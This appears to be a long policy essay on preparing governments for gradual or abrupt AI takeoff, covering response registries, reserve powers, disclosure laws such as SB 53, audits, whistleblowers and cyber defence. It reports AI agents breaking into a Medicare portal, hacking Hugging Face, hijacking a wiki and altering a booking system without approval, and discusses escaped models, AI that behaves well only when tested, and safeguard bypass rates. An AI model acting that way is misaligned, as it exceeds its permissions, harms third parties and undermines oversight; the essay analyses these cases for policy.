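Suppose a government could stop a self-copying AI only by shutting down data centres that hospitals also use, and raters gave this capability a 3 for effectiveness and a 3 for externalities. The capability would fail the no-regret test because of the harm to patients. In a global catastrophe, it would pass the insurance test, which does not count externalities. The no-regret test is also less strict than its name suggests, because a capability can pass with an externality score of 2 and raters do not compare it with the best alternative policy.

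Institutional mobilisation and joint international action ranked high under most of the rules the team tried. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start work on both before deciding how likely each crisis is or how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted a capability only where it would be decisive, with an effectiveness of 3 and externalities of no more than 2. Institutional mobilisation qualified in only 4% of scenarios under that rule, because coordination would help in many crises but would rarely be enough to end one. Containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%, the highest share.

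The other rules agree partly because they all accept an effectiveness score of 2, though they add different conditions about side effects, substitutes or severity. Only the decisive-measures rule requires a 3, and only that rule changes the ranking.

Other results weaken the case for preparing gradually. All but one of the rated capabilities generally needed advance preparation. The team measured how much of the need a competent government could not meet by improvising. This gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyber, where existing institutions could meet more of the need. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated were indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If that is right, a half-finished system might be of little use in the crises that people who expect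 an abrupt takeoff fear most.

Four capabilities were useful in existential scenarios but not in global catastrophes. All four were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. Gathering information would not by itself give a government the power to contain any of these. Winter and Bullock's plan would therefore need strong if-then rules to cover the worst cases.

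Mengesha and colleagues call their results illustrative, and their study has serious limits. They did the rating themselves, covering only 13 of the 65 capabilities with at most two raters for each, and had not yet coded the severity of the cyber scenarios. The scenarios also lean towards a fast takeoff. Every scenario fitted at least two of the five possible worlds for 2030 that the UK Government Office for Science has described, but only 14% fitted the one called "Slow Burn".

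More raters would make the scores more reliable but would not correct the choice of scenarios. Every scenario is a crisis, so none represents a gradual takeoff in which nothing terrible happens and the government never uses the capabilities it paid for. The method can help a government choose between capabilities once it has decided to prepare for AI crises. To judge whether preparing is worth the cost in both kinds of takeoff, analysts would have to add uneventful scenarios.

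Two of the team's recommendations would cost so little that the case for them doesn't depend much on the ratings. Governments could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check which contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would help in an emergency. In the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid, officials had to build such networks after each crisis had begun.

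### A registry of response plans

A lead agency also needs to know what everyone else will do. An earlier paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), proposes a Scenario Response Registry for this purpose. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans in which they state what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and conflicts.

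Suppose an AI company plans to respond to an escaped model by asking its cloud provider to shut down the servers, while the provider plans not to cut off any paying customer without a court order. Each plan could seem reasonable on its own, but together they would leave the model running for days. The registry would give the two companies a chance to discover the conflict before a model escapes.

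Companies that filed good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger occurred and they failed to act. The bond would be difficult to enforce if people disagreed about whether the trigger had occurred, and such disagreement is most likely in a fast, confusing crisis. A minimal version could omit the bond. Mengesha thinks a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises would be enough to start, and countries could begin on their own or in pairs.

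Mengesha argues that so little of this exists because the benefits of robustness are spread across society, while the burden falls on whoever has to slow development, limit deployment or pay for standby capacity. Every company would like the others to carry that burden. Companies also gain from moving fast, and keeping their intentions vague helps them bargain with regulators and rivals. A published trigger would take away some of that freedom, and one that went off by mistake could discredit the whole scheme.

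Uncertainty about danger makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid crossing a catastrophic climate threshold. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Companies that disagree about which AI capabilities are dangerous may also fail to cooperate. Companies could use the registry to see what the others planned to do, though it wouldn't settle that disagreement.

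This explanation complements that of Kapoor and Narayanan, who stressed the difficulty of passing laws and coordinating agencies when explaining why governments have neglected resilience. It also suggests that a voluntary registry could attract the companies that need it least. Mengesha acknowledges that some participants might file impressive plans that they had no ability or intention to carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these plans, and would be useful whether takeoff was gradual or abrupt.

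### Whether the preparations would be ready

People who expect AGI soon usually object that there may not be time for any of this. Sarma and colleagues accept that much of the preparation could come too late, and advise governments to prioritize measures they can carry out quickly. A government could name a lead agency or hold an exercise within weeks, whereas a new testing institution might take years.

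The earlier invented example gives an idea of how much this matters. There, standing capacity cost 5 points in a gradual takeoff and gained 35 in an abrupt one, which made it worthwhile once p, the chance of abrupt takeoff, passed 12.5%. Now let r be the chance that the capacity is ready in time, and assume that it is worthless in an abrupt takeoff if it isn't. Building it is then better than waiting when

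p > 5 ÷ (5 + 35r)

The threshold rises to about 22% if r is 50%, 36% if r is 25%, and 59% if r is 10%. Cheap preparations can therefore be worth making even if they will probably be late, but the case for them is much weaker if they have almost no chance of being ready in time.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that policies to preserve options, such as transparency laws and data collection, "are not enough". He had supported such policies earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. Anthropic had seen the same problem in its own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that mattered little could take up most of the effort.

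Amodei changed his position after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could pose serious risks to computer security. He now wants regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

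Amodei also thinks that AI may eventually need rules closer to those for nuclear materials, but he does not want to write them yet. He too is keeping an option open, but at a higher level of regulation. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will stop being sufficient once serious dangers appear, so they disagree with him mainly about whether those dangers have already appeared. One reader of Bullock's article commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. A government that had built the capacity without agreeing when to use it would have to settle that question during a crisis.

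Amodei's plan warrants caution. He runs one of the companies it would regulate, and large companies can afford testing more easily than smaller rivals. His threshold for computing power could also become outdated, a problem Winter and Bullock want to solve with flexible definitions. Although the tests would cover automated research, the power he describes is over deployment, so it could come too late in an abrupt takeoff, like the licence in the earlier example.

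### Whether powers in reserve invite misuse

Even if a government has the right powers in time, it may use them for the wrong purpose. Bullock says he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities. He and Winter argue that the powers they recommend mostly concern information and staffing, which are hard to misuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Clark supports all their recommendations but worries more about misuse. He warns that a sufficiently motivated government can make a power much more forceful than its drafters imagined.

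Events in June 2026 gave Clark's warning some support. President Trump signed an executive order providing for a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Just Security, a law and policy publication, noted that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing system, and that courts would quickly block one without a legal basis. But *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that on June 12 the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval.

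The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as an involuntary system of approval before release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not make it public. Critics also questioned the administration's motives. The official reason was security, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was continuing a feud with Anthropic over military use of its Claude models.

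This history doesn't show that governments would behave better with fewer prepared powers. The administration controlled the release of models even though Congress had not given it the power to license them. Winter and Bullock had described a similar problem in April. They wrote that in an earlier dispute with Anthropic, the government seemed to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for its position in contract negotiations. A law specifying when officials could block a model, and what evidence they needed, might have made both interventions easier to challenge.

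However, it weakens the claim that powers to gather information are safe. A company that needs the government's goodwill may treat a voluntary request as an order. An agency that holds every developer's test results can also find a plausible reason to act against a developer that has annoyed the president.

The supervision Winter and Bullock rely on also has a weakness. They want Congress and the White House to oversee the agencies, but in June the pressure came from the administration itself. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that, under a Supreme Court decision of June 29, the president can now dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An expert agency is a weaker check on a president who can dismiss the people who run it.

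Amodei's proposal includes two safeguards that would help. The government could block a model only for one of the four risks he lists, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Winter and Bullock suggest a third, forbidding officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

A legislature could add an expiry date to each reserve power and require officials to publish their reasons and defend them in court. These checks take time, which may be scarce in an abrupt takeoff, so the legislature could let officials act at once when a trigger occurs but have the restriction end automatically after a few weeks unless a court approves it. A government could still abuse the power for those few weeks, but it would have to show a court its evidence to keep the restriction in place.

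## Transparency, auditing and government expertise

The joint statement from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams grew out of a failed search for disagreements. *Live Debate*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had announced an online debate between Lifland and Kapoor for May 2025. In July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none, since they still disagreed wildly about the long run. Carlini then brought the wider group together and wrote a first draft, which the others reworked before Asterisk published it in November.

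Both groups support these policies:

- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and should explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate AI systems regularly, both during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and outside safety researchers should have "safe harbours", meaning protection from legal action over their tests.
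- Governments should build the technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems.
- Alignment research deserves more investment, but developers also need controls that work if alignment fails.
- Governments should help useful AI spread through the economy.
- Governments should look out for rapid AI progress in secret.

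The list leaves out licences, chip controls and pauses. The two groups also didn't specify which companies the rules should cover, how quickly companies should report problems, or what a government should do if an auditor found something alarming. Legislators have to settle these details to put the list into practice, and much of the policies' value depends on them.

### Disclosing safety measures

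Disclosure appeals to both camps because it produces evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California responded with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to publish them.

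The law requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework, as Fortune (2026) explained in August. Each framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies must follow their frameworks and not make misleading statements about doing so, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026).

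In a gradual takeoff, this kind of disclosure gets more useful every year. Researchers can compare what companies promised with what went wrong, and legislators can turn the practices that worked into rules for all companies. The main danger is that frameworks become vague legal documents that nobody reads. A company can also avoid violations by promising little, and one that loses a dispute over its framework can write a weaker one next time. In February, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required, and OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group complained again in September, this time that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control.

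In an abrupt takeoff, the most useful disclosure would come before takeoff began. A company could state, for example, what it would do if its AI started to carry out most of its research. Once takeoff is under way, a document published with each product release may come too late, because the company could have been using the model internally for months. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the state would get about four during a year-long takeoff. But the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company whose duty to report depends on having done a risk assessment has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly.

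The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 shows that legislators tried to limit the cost of disclosure for small companies. They required safety frameworks only from large developers, and a less demanding transparency report from developers with less than $500 million in revenue. This is sensible in a gradual takeoff, where small companies provide useful competition, but it leaves a gap in an abrupt one, because a company with almost no revenue could raise billions from investors and spend the money on building superintelligence.

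### What the law requires in late 2026

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws that three American states have passed. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act follow California's general approach. The European Union's AI Act determines coverage differently, by how much computation a model took to train, regardless of the developer's revenue.

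| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models that took over 10^26 operations to train; the main duties apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or more | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue threshold | Models that took over 10^25 operations to train, and others that the Commission designates |
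| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
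| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

European companies and foreign companies that sell in Europe must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the computation threshold. This could warn officials early, since developers often know before training starts how much computation they will use. However, the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

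Congress has passed no equivalent law, and the federal review framework of June 2026 is officially voluntary. The lack of binding federal rules matters more in an abrupt takeoff. If a company's report suggested a threat to national security, a state would probably need the federal government's help to respond. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. Legislators could notice and fix this problem in a gradual takeoff, but in a one-year takeoff the warning might stay with a state agency that could do nothing about it.

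### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, but it got some from the Medicare portal. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

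Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs how the Australian government learned of the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for security tips. Staff there read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

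The delay came to about 92 days. Up to 54 of them passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told Services Australia, and the last nine within the Australian government. If California's 15-day deadline had applied in Australia and covered this incident, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the email forward by nearly four weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI couldn't report the breach before noticing it.

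The attack on Hugging Face the following month raises the same problem. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice its agent's days of hacking until well after the threat was over and someone had alerted the FBI (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). A duty to monitor agents while they work might therefore achieve more than a shorter deadline.

The harm in Australia was minor, and in a gradual takeoff a three-month delay would be annoying but tolerable. Governments could still learn from the incident, as aviation authorities learn from near misses. In a one-year takeoff, 92 days is a quarter of the time available. At the tenfold pace MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, two and a half years of ordinary technological progress would happen in those 92 days, and the agent that broke in might be several generations out of date before any minister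 heard about it.

American state law would probably not have required a report. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass death or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception both occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

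Arnold and Llerena consider it unclear whether even the Hugging Face attack met them. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems fairer, since OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. But if lawyers can disagree about this for weeks, a company that would rather not disclose an incident has an easy excuse. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law does not aim to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

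Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that change what people know about the risks, such as an unexpected hacking ability or a failed safeguard, even if no one was hurt. They also want more detail than existing state laws require, which is little more than a date and a short summary. Outsiders would need to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long the company took to regain control. To limit the reporting burden, companies could send a brief notice at once and the details later, or combine minor incidents in a periodic report. This would suit both gradual and abrupt takeoff, as long as officials could demand the details immediately in an emergency.

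Australia has accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting of AI breaches and a regulator that could impose large penalties, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The bill is due in 2027, so companies don't have to report breaches yet. The recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

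OpenAI has also changed its position on California's SB 53. It opposed the bill before it passed, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's support doesn't prove that smaller rivals could comply with stricter rules cheaply.

### Independent audits

Auditors check whether what a company says about itself is true. In a gradual takeoff, they would probably do the most good by examining AI products in use. Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but studies in hospitals showed otherwise. Over the years, auditors could also develop common standards, which would let a hospital or an insurer rely on an audit without repeating it. As in accounting, an auditor who depends on a company's fees may be reluctant to criticise it, and a long checklist can cost a small developer a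 great deal without making its product safer.

In an abrupt takeoff, an audit of released products could miss the most dangerous model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unreleased model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block risky hacking. An auditor who examined only the public version would have tested a different system. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public gets. The two groups behind the joint statement asked for audits during training, apparently for this reason.

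Auditors also need to be free to ask awkward questions. OpenAI gave outside investigators access after the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately given what it knew and when. A government would want to know that before trusting the company with a more powerful model. Voluntary access can go further, as it did when Anthropic let the evaluation organisation METR study internal data on the pace of Anthropic's research, but a company can withdraw it at any time.

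SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, and Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen the system for evaluating companies' claims. Even good auditors might fail in an abrupt takeoff if each audit took three months and the company replaced its best model every two months. They might also face an AI that could tell when it was being tested and behaved well only then. Auditors who work inside the company year-round would solve the timing problem, but such an AI might still fool them.

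### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

Employees can warn the public about what a company hides from its auditors. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and some of its employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, as Nolan (2026) recounted in Fortune. Legal protection would let such employees go to a regulator, which can demand documents, instead of relying on a journalist to work out what happened.

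SB 53 protects few whistleblowers. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law's specific protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices an agent copying itself may not qualify.

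In a gradual takeoff, that gap would matter less, because lawsuits, journalists and angry customers also expose problems. In an abrupt takeoff, perhaps a few dozen people would know what the company's best system could do, and a warning from one of them might reach the government faster than any formal report. The number of potential whistleblowers could also shrink just when the government needed them most. As AI took over more of the research, fewer people would see its details, and an AI system might not report its own developer or another AI.

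Safe harbours are more useful in a gradual takeoff. They let independent researchers look for flaws in AI products without fear that a company will sue them or close their accounts, and the flaws they find often affect ordinary users. A badly drafted safe harbour could protect criminals who claim to be researchers, so companies would need a way to distinguish them from real ones. In an abrupt takeoff, outsiders could still find warning signs in released models, but they couldn't test an internal model unless the company gave them access. This limit is no reason to oppose safe harbours, since they cost governments almost nothing.

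### Technical staff in government

Reports and audits do little good if nobody in government understands them. The Medicare email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and those who read it then had to confirm that the flaw was real. Australia had capable people, including those at its cybersecurity agency and AI Safety Institute, which both took part in the later review, but no one had arranged for OpenAI's message to reach them. An agreed emergency contact at each AI company and each government would be cheap and could have saved much of those nine days.

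In a gradual takeoff, technical staff would mostly do less dramatic work, such as helping agencies buy AI systems that do what the seller claims and helping regulators revise rules as the technology changes. They could also test models for national security risks and organise defences that AI companies can't provide, such as repairs to hospital computers. In the long term, governments might lose interest, or staff who have spent ten years in an agency might no longer understand the newest systems.

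In an abrupt takeoff, hiring would be too slow to help, so governments would have to rely on the experts they already had. They would also compete with AI companies for the same people. By the time Carnegie published *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, although another author had joined the California office that receives incident reports. The Australian Computer Society's chief executive raised a similar concern about the planned regulator in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), asking where the capable people were in the government's plan.

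Building government expertise has the fewest drawbacks of any policy in the statement. It burdens no company, and it makes every other measure work better whether takeoff is gradual or abrupt. But experts who see a danger still need someone with the legal power to act on it, and the statement does not specify who should have that power.

### Critical systems and alignment research

Both groups oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. In a gradual takeoff, this mainly prevents accidents caused by unreliable software. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, highlighted an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting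 list without its user's approval and could not undo the change. The same behaviour in a power grid's control system could be disastrous.

Such a rule could fail slowly, without anyone deciding to abandon it. If an AI's advice is right 99 times out of 100, the official who has to approve it will probably stop checking. The rule also has a drawback in a gradual takeoff, because some AI systems may eventually run parts of a hospital or a power grid more safely than people do.

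In an abrupt takeoff, the aim is to keep a misaligned system from gaining power. It is then especially important that the rule covers technology companies and data centres, since an AI company that let its models direct their own research would arguably be breaking it. But the rule constrains only what people hand over, and nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face or to the non-public Medicare data.

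The two sides also differ on how long they expect the rule to last. Kokotajlo's group added a note that it may one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI and deciding how to use it will remain work for people.

The two groups agree even less about alignment. Both would fund several kinds of research, including monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and studying its internal workings. Both also say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment one safeguard among several. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems but consider alignment essential for strong AGI, because they expect the other safeguards to fail.

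This disagreement would matter to a government deciding how to spend $100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably want much of the money to go on monitoring, access controls and better security for the organisations that use AI. Kokotajlo's group would have good reason to put most of it into alignment, because they think nothing else would work for long. If takeoff were gradual, a mistake in either direction would waste some money, but the government could correct it in the next budget. If takeoff were abrupt, the next budget might come too late. Even a large alignment programme could fail in that case, because researchers might need years to find a solution and have only months.

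### Diffusion and secrecy

The two groups also support diffusion while expecting different futures. Their shared reasons include immediate benefits to users, better defences against AI-enabled attacks, and a chance to learn what AI does well and badly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these benefits to keep growing for decades, so for them diffusion is most of the point of AI. Kokotajlo's group agrees that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI is close, but thinks that period may be short. Its support for diffusion therefore doesn't extend to every later system, and under Plan A it would stop companies from training new open-weight models. A subsidy that helps clinics adopt today's AI should satisfy both groups, but they would probably disagree about a subsidy for whatever AI exists in 2032.

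The two groups are closer on secrecy. Despite their doubts about recursive self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. Both groups want the public to learn quickly what the latest AI can do, which rules companies try to instil in it, how they control it, and what has gone wrong. In a gradual takeoff, the same information would help customers choose products and researchers improve them. Companies would lose some trade secrets, and rivals or criminals might learn from the details. Companies could give the most sensitive parts only to a government agency, although the public would then have to trust the agency to act.

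In an abrupt takeoff, this might be the most valuable policy on the list, because every other response depends on someone outside the company knowing that takeoff has begun. It is also the hardest to enforce. A company that believed it was months from superintelligence would have a strong incentive to delay its report, and a fine of a few million dollars would hardly deter it. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 was only a first step towards addressing recursive self-improvement, and that California will still have to respond to it. Even if a company reported promptly and honestly, officials would have to decide what to do. Narayanan might use the report to insist that people stay involved in the company's research, while Kokotajlo might want the research to stop.

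## Defences against cyberattack, engineered disease and other misuse

A warning about a dangerous AI capability is also useful to hospitals, banks and health ministries, provided they can strengthen their defences before someone uses the capability against them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use the term "adaptation" for reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who can get them. They compare it to preparing for a warmer climate, as opposed to cutting emissions.

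Proponents of adaptation see it as a necessary addition to limits on models, because those limits get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

### Avoid, defend or remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if the attempt succeeds.

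Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets. As avoidance, the company could make its employees' contact details harder to find. As a defence, it could train staff to spot such emails and require a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer of the stolen files wouldn't know which to believe.

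Remedies have an advantage when people disagree about the future, because they often work whatever caused the harm. A hospital's backup generator supplies power whether the outage was caused by a cyberattack, a storm or a mistake by the power company. Avoidance and defence usually depend more on predicting what attackers will do.

Many of these measures are old ideas that nobody has carried out. *AI Could Break Things; Let's Use It As a Wakeup Call*, an essay on AI policy, gives the example of criminals who persuade a mobile carrier to move a victim's phone number to their own SIM card, and so receive the victim's login codes. Without waiting for a forecast about AI, carriers could tighten their procedures at their own expense, and banks could stop relying on text messages for login codes.

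Delay is the main weakness of adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and warn that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond.

### How much time defenders have

Much of the time to adapt comes from the lag between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming available to everyone. Researchers usually measure this lag with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

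The latest estimate is that open-weight models lag six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026. The best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. For AI abilities in general, Epoch AI estimated in May that the lag had averaged four months since January.

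Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, found that an open-weight model released in June was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, but only as capable overall as one from December. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or not. It seems reasonable to plan cyber defences around a lag of half a year, though the real lag may be shorter.

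Defenders have already had one such head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, also has strong cyberattack abilities. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time. They were writing for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also say the model can help defenders.

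Defenders may not get to use the whole lag. If a company keeps a new model to itself for two months before showing it to them, a six-month lag leaves them four months. If someone steals the model, defenders may have no time.

The speed of progress determines how large an advantage the lag represents. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking tasks by how long they take a person. The length of task that AI could complete had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long. In general,

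advantage of the best models = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If an abrupt takeoff cut the doubling time to one month and the lag stayed the same, the best models could handle tasks about 50 times as long as the lagging models could. Defenders with access to the best models would be far more skilled than attackers without it, but they would still have less than six months to use that advantage.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

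AI is already very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 in critical programs. Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about 12% (Anthropic 2026). That share should rise, because some of the reports were recent. But Anthropic's models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws in total, of which outside security firms had reviewed fewer than 6,400.

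Reviewing AI's reports of software flaws matters because AI is better at finding flaws than at judging how serious they are. Of the flaws people checked in an earlier batch that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, Anthropic found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved such a high rating. Without the review, maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, would have to sort through the reports themselves.

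Organisations with paid staff can patch flaws faster. CyberScoop reports that business customers used an Anthropic security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI companies pay for much of the search for flaws in open-source software, while maintainers do much of the repair, often unpaid. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security, to help maintainers process the reports, according to Help Net Security. Governments and the companies that depend on this software could also pay maintainers directly. Criminals exploited such flaws long before AI could find them, so the money would be well spent even if AI stopped improving.

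The delay before users install a fix is also becoming more dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) warn that attackers can now use AI to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public but before users receive it, and that even weekly browser updates may be too slow.

### The cost of haste

Hurried repairs can themselves take important systems offline. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of outages in November 2026. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency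 all had problems the next day.

The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on patching. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and an October alert had urged organisations to fix them. Clayton told Fox News that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" as expected after the repairs. The agency said only that an internal classified network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since maintenance can include patching.

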